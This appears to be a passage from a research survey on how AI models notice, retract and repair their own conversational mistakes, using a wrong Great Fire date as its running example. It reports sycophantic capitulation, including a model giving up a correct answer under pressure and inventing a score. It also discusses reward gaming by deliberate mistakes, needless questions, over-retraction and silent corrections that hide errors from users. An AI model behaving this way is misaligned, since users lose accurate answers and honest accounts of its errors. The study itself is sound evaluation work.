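### Revising what depended on the mistake

Once the assistant withdraws the date, it has to decide which other claims to withdraw and which to keep. Suppose the user had also written that the fire happened under Charles II, because he was king in 1665. That reason no longer supports the claim, but Charles was still king in 1666, so the claim should stay.

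Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this distinction on ten open models of up to 32 billion parameters in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. In their simplest task, the model must pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C might score 7, 9 and 5, with priority for B. The model picks B. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate scores higher than B, so the answer should change.

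Every model picked the right candidate at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay. The other three tasks involved tracking changing facts (bAbI) and drawing logical conclusions (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy, first when models answered directly and then when they wrote a brief reason before answering.

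| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The task with the candidates gives the clearest comparison, because models often got the other problems wrong even before anyone withdrew anything. The tendency is not universal, since on bAbI, models that answered directly did better when the answer should stay the same.

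The 93.1% may also overstate how well models revised their answers. A model that simply dropped the candidate who had lost priority and picked the best of the rest would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stay. Some of the written reasons that Park and colleagues examined also seemed to exclude the candidate altogether. Llama-3.1-8B, however, did well in both cases, scoring 96.8% and 91.1%.

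Instructions helped only a little, far less than training on examples of withdrawn support. In five of the models, telling them to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate.

These results suggest that an assistant repairing the museum panel might over-correct. If it changed everything connected with 1665, it might delete the height of the plague, which is correctly dated, or the reference to Charles II. New errors would then replace the old ones. The experiment was easier than the museum case in one respect, because the user named the exact statement to withdraw and the model had only one conclusion to reconsider. In a long conversation, an assistant would first have to find all the conclusions it needed to reconsider.

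### Finding the turn that went wrong

A user may know that something is wrong without knowing where the problem began. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces a method called Loci for this situation. Loci is designed for cases where an assistant has misread what the user wants, rather than for false facts, but tracing the error back is a similar problem in both.

Loci treats the assistant's understanding as a list of notes, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects a proposal, at least one note is probably wrong. The method considers every remaining possibility x and estimates b(x), the probability that x is what the user wants. Each note then gets a score:

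- score of a note = the sum of b(x) over all the possibilities that the note rules out

A note scores high if it rules out many likely explanations of the failure. In an invented example, an assistant has noted that a user wants a direct flight that leaves before 6 p.m. and costs under £200. The user rejects the only flight that fits, and four others remain. Two fail only because they leave after 6 p.m., one fails only because it is not direct, and one is neither direct nor under £200.

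Suppose each note has a 0.9 chance of being right. In the simplest version of the method, a flight's weight is 0.9 for every note it fits multiplied by 0.1 for every note it breaks:

- Each of the three flights that break one note: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
- The flight that breaks two notes: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- Total: 3 × 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.252

The note about the time excludes two flights, so its score is 0.162 ÷ 0.252, or about 0.64. The note about direct flights scores 0.36 and the one about price 0.04. The scores can add up to more than 1 because more than one note may be wrong.

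The assistant then acts on the highest score. If the score is low, the assistant keeps the note. If it is moderate, the assistant asks the user to confirm the note, and if it is very high, the assistant deletes the note without asking. Confirming a note takes the user a little time, while deleting a good one means the assistant has to ask for the information again.

Morosini and colleagues tested this mainly on a version of Twenty Questions. When they planted errors in half of the turns, the highest rate tested, Loci's top-scoring note was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method. They also let Llama 3.1 8B play and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, it needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to recover with Loci, 20.2 when it checked its notes from newest to oldest, and 41.8 when it started over. Across the four subject areas, Loci reduced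 the number of interactions needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative.

Starting again was less wasteful in a test based on bookings and similar requests. It took an average of 3.17 interactions, compared with 2.63 for Loci, and did better than the other simple methods. A user with only a few requirements can repeat them with little effort.

The model was worse at finding its own errors. Using Loci's scores to rank earlier turns by how likely they were to need repair shortened recovery by an average of 41.1% compared with using Llama's own rankings. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreading may also distort the model's diagnosis, and they recommend using a separate program for diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so a leading assistant might diagnose its own errors much better.

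Loci needs a failure to start from, and the museum user has no reason to reject anything. That would change if a colleague told them that London marked the 350th anniversary of the fire in 2016, and they passed this on to the assistant. The panel could be wrong because the assistant had the wrong date for the fire or because someone added 350 incorrectly, or it could be right if the city held its events a year late. An assistant that only changed 2015 to 2016 would satisfy the user, but the panel would then put the fire in 1665 and its 350th anniversary 351 years later. To find the mistake, the assistant has to confirm that 1665 plus 350 is 2015 and then recheck the date of the fire.

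## Which repair behaviours training could instil

Developers already ask for some repair behaviours in their written standards. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to take ownership of their mistakes and be honest about them. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to change a position solely to agree with the user. Whether a model behaves this way depends on its training, and the evidence varies considerably between behaviours.

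| Behaviour | In the museum conversation | Training evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering a retraction | "In 1665. No, that's wrong, it was 1666." | Works in small models, which also retract more right answers |
| Answering without relying on an earlier mistake | The panel says 1666 although the transcript says 1665 | Large gains on mathematics, smaller ones elsewhere |
| Revising dependent claims | The title goes, the plague date stays | Large gains on short puzzles, with weak transfer |
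| Asking before proceeding | "Is the panel for adults or schoolchildren?" | Works for ambiguous requests, with many needless questions |
| Holding a right answer | The assistant keeps to 1666 when the user insists on 1665 | Some indirect successes |
| Marking confidence | "1665, I think, but check before printing" | A crude version works; its effect on users is untested |
| Checking a claim when the user first builds on it | The assistant looks up the date before suggesting a title | Apparently only proposed |

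### What preference training rewards

Developers usually train a chat model first on example conversations and then on preferences. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues tested how each training stage affects grounding. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, saved ten versions of it during each stage, and had every version write the emotional supporter's turns in human conversations. They then measured how well the model agreed with the human supporter about when to acknowledge, clarify or ask a follow-up. Training on example conversations made no clear difference. Agreement fell as preference training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

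The model still used grounding acts. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of its turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. The additional acknowledgements came at moments when a person would not have made them. In another family of models, trained on human preferences, both the rate of grounding acts and the agreement with people on when to use them fell.

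The preference data partly explain this. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

These are old models, and developers have changed their data since. The problem probably remains wherever a rater judges one reply at a time. Suppose the museum user asks for a panel title, and a rater compares "Two Disasters, One Year" with a reply that stops to check the date. A rater who doesn't know the year sees that the first reply does the job and the second delays it. Checking could save the museum from reprinting the panel, but that benefit comes several turns later and doesn't affect the rating. Tsui likewise attributes the scarcity of corrections in training data to raters and writers who favour polished text.

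Instructing an assistant to use repair behaviours is a poor substitute for training it to do so. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and give acknowledgements where appropriate, its follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of turns, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Its few clarifications matched the human ones slightly less often than chance would predict.

### Volunteering a retraction

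Yang and Jia trained models to retract wrong answers by fine-tuning each model on its own answers to questions, with "is the correct answer" added after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions of the same kinds. The figures for right answers are calculated from the published ones, assuming that half of the answers in each test were right, which seems roughly correct.

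| Questions | Wrong answers retracted, before → after | Right answers retracted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces and professions | 26% → 85% | 3% → 24% |
| Celebrities' parents | 15% → 90% | 4% → 10% |

The model became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the side effect of retracting right answers matters more in ordinary use, where most answers are right. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 50 were wrong, then at the rates for birthplaces and professions it would retract about 42 of the wrong answers and about 225 of the right ones. The rates on everyday questions could be quite different, since Yang and Jia chose questions that tend to produce mistakes.

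The training seems to have changed more than the model's phrasing. Afterwards, the probe readings that Yang and Jia interpret as the model's momentary belief matched the facts better. Pushing the activations in the old "incorrect" direction still made the model retract, and it now did so every time.

An alternative method leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate probe checks each answer, and the software shifts the model's activations only when the probe flags a mistake. This raised the share of wrong answers retracted from 26% to 74%, and 81% of the retractions were justified. The method requires access to the model's activations, which outside developers do not have for most commercial models.

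Tsui trained a model to correct itself by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 samples of worked reasoning, in which a model often makes a mistake, notices it and changes course. This reduced the model's blind spot, the gap between how well it recovers from a user's errors and from its own, by 76%. The tests involved mathematics, but over 98% of the samples did not, so the model appears to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

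Even the improved model reached the right answer on the school arithmetic problems only 36% of the time when the planted error was its own and 56% when it was the user's. The corrections also came while the model was still writing the answer that contained the error. Correcting errors at that stage would help an assistant about to write "1665", but it is less clear that it would help one that wrote "1665" three turns ago, and neither study tested this.

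### Answering past an earlier mistake

Lin and colleagues took a different approach, which they call canonical-context on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's output. Here both are copies of the same model, and only the text they read differs. The aim is for a model that has a messy conversation in front of it to answer as it would have if someone had given it the whole problem cleanly. The training works as follows:

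1. A simulated user reveals a word problem piece by piece, and the model replies to each piece. The replies often contain guesses, and they stay in the transcript.
2. The copy being trained (the student) reads the transcript and writes a final answer.
3. A frozen copy (the teacher) reads the whole problem in one clean message. It doesn't write an answer of its own. At each point in the student's answer, it gives its probabilities for the next token.
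4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. At each point it is:

- the sum, over all possible next tokens, of s × ln(s ÷ t), where s is the student's probability for the token and t is the teacher's

Suppose the next token has to be a year. The student, with the wrong date in its context, gives 1665 a probability of 0.7 and 1666 a probability of 0.3. The teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3), or about 1.03, and it falls to zero if the student's probabilities come to match the teacher's. The penalty comes from the high probability the student gives to 1665, which the teacher gives a low one.

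Lin and colleagues train only the student's final answer. The student produced its earlier replies before the user had supplied all the facts, so training those replies to match the teacher's would penalise it for lacking information it had not yet been given.

Training on about 6,000 such conversations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems given in pieces from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on problems given whole stayed at 90.2%. The results were more striking when the researchers put a wrong answer next to a complete problem.

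| What the model received | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The complete problem | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| The same, plus a wrong answer in the assistant's turn | 33.0% | 89.3% |
| The same, plus a wrong answer as a hint from the user | 63.1% | 88.3% |

The benefit carried over to five kinds of non-mathematical task, such as writing code and summarising, where average scores rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same transcripts with written target answers did not improve scores on the mathematics problems, though it helped on other tasks. The gain varied by model. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B improved by only 1.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 7.

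The method works when a model would answer correctly in a clean context, which fits the Great Fire mistake because a current assistant asked afresh would almost certainly say 1666. But nothing in the training rewards the model for telling the user that an earlier answer was wrong, so it might switch to 1666 in its next draft without mentioning the mistake.

Training this repair is harder when the user has echoed the mistake. The teacher's clean message contains everything the user has said, which in these experiments was all true. But the museum user has said "Right, 1665". If the training data treated this as information from the user, the teacher would read the false date too, and the student would learn to keep it. Someone would have to recognise that the echo repeats the assistant's mistake and remove it. The result with the user's wrong hint suggests that the trained model may not be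 so easily misled, although in that case it could check the hint by solving the problem.

### Revising what depended on the mistake

Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on their withdrawn-support puzzles, in which losing one reason for an answer sometimes changes the answer. They trained a separate version of each model on each kind of puzzle, and also tested the version trained to choose a candidate on the other kinds. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

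| Test | Trained on the same task: should stay | Trained on the same task: should change | Trained only on candidates: should stay | Trained only on candidates: should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | +44.5 | +9.2 | – | – |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Training on the right task can almost eliminate over-correction. Before training, Qwen3-14B kept 17.1% of the answers it should have kept when choosing candidates. After training, it kept 99.8% and did no worse on the answers it should have changed. The training used only hundreds of base examples per task.

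Transfer was much weaker and less consistent. Training on candidates raised Gemma-3-4B's score on FOLIO answers that should stay the same by 23.4 points, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 10.8. The models may have learned the pattern of one puzzle more than the general idea of looking for other reasons, a possibility Park and colleagues leave open.

A training set for conversations like the museum one would need transcripts labelled to show which claims depend on which others. The dates, titles and plans would have to vary enough that the model could not infer the answer from surface patterns. The training set would also have to teach the model to find the dependent claims, which the puzzles did not require because each had only one conclusion.

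### Asking a question before proceeding

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, can teach models to ask for clarification. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for using the right format and for asking questions that a second model judged relevant, clear and specific. The trained model's success rate on simulated booking tasks rose from about 26% to 46%, without longer conversations.

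Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also penalised needless questions. Their reward has a part for the final answer, a part for how much the user's reply helped, and a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. It had never asked before this stage, so this is a big improvement. But only about 16% of the requests in this collection were ambiguous, so at those rates roughly six in ten of its questions would be needless.

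Neither project deals with a false premise. A clarifying question works because the user knows which year's figures they want. If the assistant asks "Was it definitely 1665?", the museum user can only repeat what the assistant told them. Li and colleagues measure the value of a reply by comparing the probability a frozen model assigns to the right answer with and without that reply. "Yes, 1665" would probably make 1666 less likely, so the question would earn nothing or lose points. The assistant should check this kind of question in a reference work.

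### Holding a right answer under challenge

A model that has learned to admit mistakes may also admit ones it hasn't made. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, searched for such false admissions automatically. They started with 73 conversations in which a model had answered a factual or common-sense question, and trained a small model to write the user's next messages. They rewarded the small model whenever the target model took back a correct answer with words such as "I made a mistake".

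In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The simulated user disputed this, claiming to have checked three sources, but the model kept its answer. The user then claimed that the tennis association's official website named Alexander Zverev as the winner, and demanded an apology. Qwen3-8B apologised, agreed, and made up a score for Zverev's victory.

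The search succeeded in an average of 45% of conversations across five open models, counting the better of two versions of the search for each model. Individually, the versions averaged 42% and 39%. Fixed test conversations from 2024 had succeeded against four of the five models between 0% and 1.4% of the time. The search succeeded less often against larger models, with a rate of 52% for Qwen3-8B and 21% for Qwen3-32B.

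These rates measure what a determined attacker can find, not what happens with ordinary users. The attacking model also trained on the 73 conversations used to test it, although training on just one still gave it a success rate of about 30% against one target. A model can easily say "I made a mistake", so training that rewarded those words would make these models worse.

A model also has to accept good corrections. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, argue that standard preference training doesn't teach a model to tell helpful suggestions from misleading ones. During training, they penalise the model for departing from the response it would give if it knew in advance that a partner's suggestion would not help. A separate reward for solving the task still gives the model a reason to take good advice. They report better results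 on group puzzles, both in solving the task and in reaching agreement. The balance between penalty and reward seems delicate, because too large a penalty would make an assistant ignore good corrections, such as one from a colleague who knows the fire was in 1666.

The best quantitative evidence for this behaviour is indirect. Lin and colleagues trained a model that became far less likely to adopt a user's wrong hint. The model could see the whole problem and work out the answer again. For a date, the equivalent is to recall it afresh or look it up.

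### Marking confidence and checking early

If the assistant had written "1665, I think, but check before you print", the user might never have treated the date as settled. In a very crude version of this, Yang and Jia trained models to label each answer right or wrong immediately after giving it. By the same calculation as before, Llama-3.1-8B's labels were correct about 80% of the time on birthplaces and professions. Nobody in that study read the labels, so it can't show whether people would act on them.

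A marker may not help, because general warnings did little to weaken the illusory truth effect and a marker on every answer would soon act as a general warning. To be useful, it would have to distinguish doubtful answers from the others, which is difficult when a model's internal state is often the same for right and wrong answers.

Checking a claim when the user first builds on it would avoid this difficulty, because the assistant would check only the claims that had started to matter. It would look up the date, or work it out again without using the transcript, before replying to "Right, 1665. So the fire broke out at the height of the plague." At that point there are three false claims to correct, and nobody has printed anything. None of the training methods described so far rewards a model for checking at this stage.

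### A reward for the whole conversation

A reward for repair has to cover the whole conversation, because the damage from a mistake and the benefit of correcting it both appear later. A simple version could start at zero and use these rules (the weights are invented):

- −1 for each false claim that enters the conversation because of the assistant's mistake
- +0.8 for each of these that the assistant later openly withdraws and corrects
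- −1 for each right claim that the assistant withdraws
- −0.1 for each check or question that changes nothing

| What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives 1666 at the start | 0 |
| Gives 1665 and corrects it at once | −0.2 |
| Corrects the date and the user's two conclusions at turn 4 | −0.6 |
| Corrects all four false claims after the panel has gone to the printer | −0.8 |
| Does the same, but also withdraws the right date for the plague | −1.8 |
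| Changes the date silently and leaves the rest | −4 |

Correcting a mistake restores fewer points than the assistant lost by making it. If it restored more, a model could gain points by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them. An assistant also loses points for admitting a mistake it didn't make. If it gives up the correct answer, 1666, for 1665 under pressure, it loses one point for withdrawing the true claim and another for making the false one.

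The rules also suggest when to check. Suppose a check always finds the right answer. If nobody has used a claim, checking it raises the reward by 0.8 when the claim is wrong and lowers it by 0.1 when it is right, so checking is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake is above about 11%. If the user has drawn two conclusions from the claim and is about to get a title based on them, checking raises the reward by 3.4 when the claim is wrong (from −4 to −0.6), and the threshold falls to about 3%. A model trained on this reward would have a reason to interrupt more readily as more came to depend on a claim, and to leave idle remarks alone.

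The penalty for needless checks has to be set carefully. Shaikh and colleagues point out that an assistant would be irritating if it produced a grounding act at every turn. Repairs also make responses longer, so a reward used in actual training might penalise length as well.

The training conversations would have to come in pairs in which the user behaves the same way after a false date and after a true one. Otherwise a model could score well by always retracting or never retracting. The simulated user should not know the right answer, because the museum user doesn't. Long conversations also cost much more to generate and score than single replies, which may be the main reason developers have mostly trained on single replies.

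### Editing the history instead

Software could also remove the mistake from what the model reads, without any training. Deleting the assistant's earlier turns helped with problems revealed in pieces, but it fails badly when the task depends on what those turns contain. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), every model scored 0% on a customer-support test that used software tools when its own earlier turns were deleted, because only those turns recorded what the tools had returned.

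The researchers therefore built a more selective editor. Before each reply, a second model summarises what the user wants, using only the user's messages, and compares the assistant's earlier work with this summary. It can then add its findings to the conversation as a note, or replace the conversation with the summary and any earlier work it judged correct.

When difficult problems were revealed in pieces, one version of the editor raised the success rate on programming tasks from 15.8% to 64.4%. It did not help with the software tools, where leaving the conversation unedited worked best. The method also loses good material along with the bad, since most of the correct facts that the researchers planted in the assistant's turns disappeared when the editor rebuilt a conversation.

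The editor had to write its summary without seeing the assistant's turns. When it could see them, it repeated the assistant's mistakes, and on two of three tasks the final results were worse than with no editing. Telling it to ignore those turns worked less well than hiding them.

| | Training the model | Editing the history |
|---|---|---|
| Works with models whose weights are closed | Only for their developer | Yes |
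| Extra work for each reply | Little or none | At least one more call to a model |
| Keeps useful earlier text | Yes | Partly |
| Can tell the user about the mistake | Yes, if training rewards it | Only if the edited text still mentions it |

For a factual repair, adding a note is better than rebuilding the conversation, because an assistant that can no longer see that it wrote 1665 can't tell the user that 1665 was wrong.

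The user's echo causes a more basic problem for the editor. The editor checks the assistant's work against the user's messages, so it treats the user's repetition of the mistake as independent information, which makes the mistake harder to undo. If the user had replied "Thanks", the false date would appear only in the assistant's turn, and removing that turn would remove the date. After "Right, 1665", the summary of what the user wants would probably include a display about the fire of 1665, and the assistant's wrong answer would match it.

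## How multi-turn evaluations could detect failed repair

Most existing tests can't show whether training an assistant to repair its mistakes has worked. RIFTS scores only a model's first reply. Multi-turn tests usually count errors or check the final answer, without recording whether the assistant told the user that an earlier claim was wrong.

### Counting errors turn by turn

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that checks the claims models make when answering factual questions over several turns. It contains 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Models must cite sources for their factual claims.

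A second language model judges the answers. For questions outside programming, it splits the answers into individual claims, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. Two people also checked about 120 claims, and the judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the reference was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

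At publication, the best configuration was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which hallucinated at an average rate of 30.2% across the four subjects, compared with 60.0% without search. Everyday rates should be lower because the questions deliberately call for obscure details. These models date from late 2025.

In law, research and medicine, error rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they counted how often a wrong reference from the first answer reappeared later. These are the results for five of the models on the research questions:

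| Model | Wrong references in the first answer | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Some of these repeated errors may not come from the earlier answer. A model that invents a reference might invent the same one again if asked the follow-up question in a new chat. Removing the first answer and asking again would show whether the repeat depends on it. The rising error rates are also ambiguous, because the questions change from turn to turn. In programming, error rates fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to later questions being narrower. If the follow-up questions in law or medicine asked for more obscure details, that alone could raise the error rate.

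HALLUHARD has a bigger gap as a test of repair. The simulated user only asks follow-up questions, and never repeats a claim, disputes one or brings new evidence. The instructions for extracting legal claims also tell the judge to skip expressions of uncertainty and remarks about the answer itself. An assistant that wrote "the case I cited earlier doesn't exist" would therefore probably score no better than one that quietly stopped citing the case.

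### Tracing later errors to the first one

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) separates the first mistake from the ones that follow. Part of its benchmark uses records of AI agents at work, including their reasoning and tool use. A language model inserts one error into a record, then rewrites the later turns to be consistent with it. In one case, a database returns 5 for an author, but in the altered record, the agent reports 8.

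Fourteen models judged whether each record contained an error and, if so, which turn it began in. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on the English records, at 72.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the Chinese records, the best score was 64.6%, and all the other models scored below 55%. When models correctly flagged a flawed English record, they identified the right starting turn 54% to 76% of the time.

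Models are also told to list the later errors and mark them as inherited, but the list does not affect the score. A model that traced the museum panel's problems to the assistant's first answer would get full marks even if it missed the anniversary, the plague link and the title. The models were also reviewing a finished record, which is easier in one respect than repairing a live conversation because nobody was waiting for a panel title.

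In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps track of the later claims. A language model labels the role of each utterance, such as reporting an observation, supporting a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. Ordinary software then updates a map of which claims depend on which others and whether each still stands.

When someone withdraws a claim, the software finds everything affected in rounds:

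1. Collect the claims that rest directly on the withdrawn one.
2. Add any claim that rests on something already collected.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

If the assistant withdrew the date of the fire, step 1 would collect the anniversary and the plague link. Step 2 would add the title "Two Disasters, One Year", which depends on the plague link.

He and colleagues tried this on 64 scenarios made from 16 case files. Stopping after step 1 found exactly the right claims in 13 scenarios. Following every link did so in all 64, which was guaranteed because the researchers supplied the correct links. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when it read the full file of about 51,000 tokens.

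Building the map from ordinary conversation is harder. On an invented 13-turn discussion between engineers, the best of four models labelled the utterances with an F1 score of 0.91, while a small Qwen model scored 0.59. An imperfect map still seems to help. He et al. had GPT-4o build maps from the raw text of long conversations, then tested whether questions were answered better using the maps or ordinary retrieval. When the conversation had revised a relevant premise, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval, but there was no clear difference otherwise.

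The map records which claims support others, but not whether they are true. Until somebody withdraws the 1665 date, the software will treat the panel title as well supported, because it rests on claims that both parties accept. The map can also flag claims that are still right, such as one about Charles II that the user had worked out from the wrong date. An evaluator can use the list of flagged claims to decide what to examine, but somebody still has to work out which claims are false.

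### Scoring recovery

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines a repair rate for conversations in which two partners see the same room from different positions and have to exchange messages to answer a question. The rate is the share of conversations that recovered, out of those in which the reasoning had gone wrong. It was 79.3% for pairs of people, 28.0% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, when paired with itself, and 7.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

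The gap is large, although people may have made mistakes that were easier to fix. Sikarwar and colleagues gave the judge, another Gemini model, both views of the room and the right answer, which must have made wrong turns much easier to spot. But the rate leaves out conversations that were going well, so a pair that abandoned every line of reasoning, right or wrong, could score highly.

One of the six kinds of task in *Hy-MultiTurn* tests a different part of repair, in which the user revises a value and the model has to update whatever depends on it. For instance, if an annual price equals twelve monthly payments less 20%, the model has to recalculate it when the user raises the monthly price and again when the user lowers it back. The benchmark gives partial credit for each correct detail, and also a strict score that counts only responses with every detail right. GPT-5.5 had the highest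 strict score, 41.1% across all six kinds of task. In the revision tasks, the user announces the change, so the model doesn't have to notice an error or admit to a mistake.

### A design that isolates the echo

None of these tests varies what the user says after a false claim. An experiment on the lock-in argument would have to do that while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Five things should vary:

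| What varies | Versions | In the museum conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | False, true | 1665 or 1666 |
| Who first made it | The assistant, the user | The assistant answers with the date, or the user opens with it and the assistant goes along |
| How the user then replies | Moves on | "What was on Pudding Lane?" |
| | Acknowledges | "OK" |
| | Repeats | "Right, 1665" |
| | Builds on it | "So the 350th anniversary fell in 2015" |
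| | Questions it | "1665?" |
| What evidence arrives later | None | |
| | Weak | "A colleague thinks that date is a year out" |
| | Decisive | The user pastes in an encyclopedia entry on the fire |
| When it arrives | Soon, late | One turn later or ten |

Timing doesn't apply when there is no evidence, which leaves five combinations of evidence and timing. The full design therefore has 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 kinds of conversation. Each fact should appear in all 100 kinds, so that a difference between two kinds can't come from one of them having harder facts. With 50 facts, an experimenter would run 5,000 conversations per model.

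If models retract 1665 less often after the user repeats it ("Right, 1665") than after the user moves on to a question about Pudding Lane, the repetition has made the mistake harder to undo. Comparing "OK" with "Right, 1665" would show whether the user has to restate the claim to have this effect or only acknowledge it. Varying who made the claim would show whether a model keeps the mistake because it made the claim itself or because the user did.

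Some differences between the replies need controls. "Right, 1665" repeats the figure in the transcript, and the model might keep the date just because it copies figures it has seen often. A version in which the user mentions 1665 for an unrelated reason, such as a catalogue number, would test this. A reply that builds on the claim is also longer than "OK", so it should be compared with an equally long reply about something else.

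The assistant's final task also matters. An echo might make a model more likely to find the mistake when the user asks it to check the date, but less likely to mention it when the user asks for a panel title. At least part of the experiment should include both requests and report their results separately, since the two effects could cancel out in an average.

### Why evidence has to arrive later

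Models seldom correct themselves without new evidence, whatever the user says, which caused the floor effect in Tran's comparison. Later evidence should raise the retraction rate enough for any effect of the echo to show. It also suits the argument that an echoed mistake is harder to undo, because that difficulty can be observed only when something contradicts the mistake.

Evidence can also be too strong. A model that reads an encyclopedia entry giving the date as September 1666 may correct itself nearly every time, with or without the echo. This ceiling effect would hide lock-in just as the floor effect would. Weak evidence is therefore likely to be the most informative condition. Decisive evidence is still useful, because a model that keeps to 1665 after reading the entry can't be doing so for lack of information.

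The weak evidence can have the same wording whether the claim is true or false. "A colleague thinks that date is a year out" is an equally good reason to check 1665 or 1666. In both cases the assistant should check the date and change it only if it was wrong. Decisive evidence can't be worded the same for both, because a genuine encyclopedia entry will confirm a true date.

Presenting evidence of the mistake late in a conversation tests the claim that late repairs are harder and less complete. In some of these conversations, the turns between the mistake and the evidence should be about other subjects, so that evaluators can separate the effect of delay from the effect of extra claims that depend on the mistake.

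### What to measure

A single score would run together the five parts of a repair, so the experiment needs several measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Retraction rate | The share of false-claim conversations in which the assistant openly withdraws the claim |
| Turns until repair | The number of assistant turns from the arrival of the evidence to the retraction |
| Dependent claims revised | Of the later claims that the mistake made false, the share that the assistant corrects or withdraws |
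| Silent switches | The share of false-claim conversations in which the assistant starts using the right answer without saying that the old one was wrong |
| Over-correction rate | The share of true-claim conversations in which the assistant withdraws the claim |
| The user's final belief | What people who took part think the answer is afterwards, and how sure they are |

Some conversations will end without a repair. Leaving them out of the average number of turns to repair would make a model that repairs quickly or not at all look better than it is. A better measure is the share of conversations repaired by each turn, such as 30% after one turn and 45% after three.

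Evaluations should give dependent claims both partial and strict scores, as in Hy-MultiTurn. An assistant that corrects the anniversary and the plague link but leaves the title has revised two of the three claims, yet the panel would still go to the printer with a false title.

Evaluations need to count silent switches separately, because a test of final answers would treat them as successes. The harm may appear in what users believe, so experimenters could ask people for the date of the fire after they close the chat and again a week later, and only then tell them which of the assistant's claims were false. Experimenters could also assign some people to restate the date and others to reply "Thanks", a comparison that existing research on users lacks.

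### Why the retraction rate can mislead

Suppose two models each go through 100 conversations with a false claim and 100 matched conversations with a true one. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims retracted | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| True claims retracted | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Difference between the rates | 30 points | 35 points |
| Share of all retractions that were justified | 67% | 89% |

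Model B is better at telling false claims from true ones, as measured by the difference between the two rates. Model A has the higher retraction rate, but a model could reach 100% on that measure by withdrawing every claim, which would make the difference zero.

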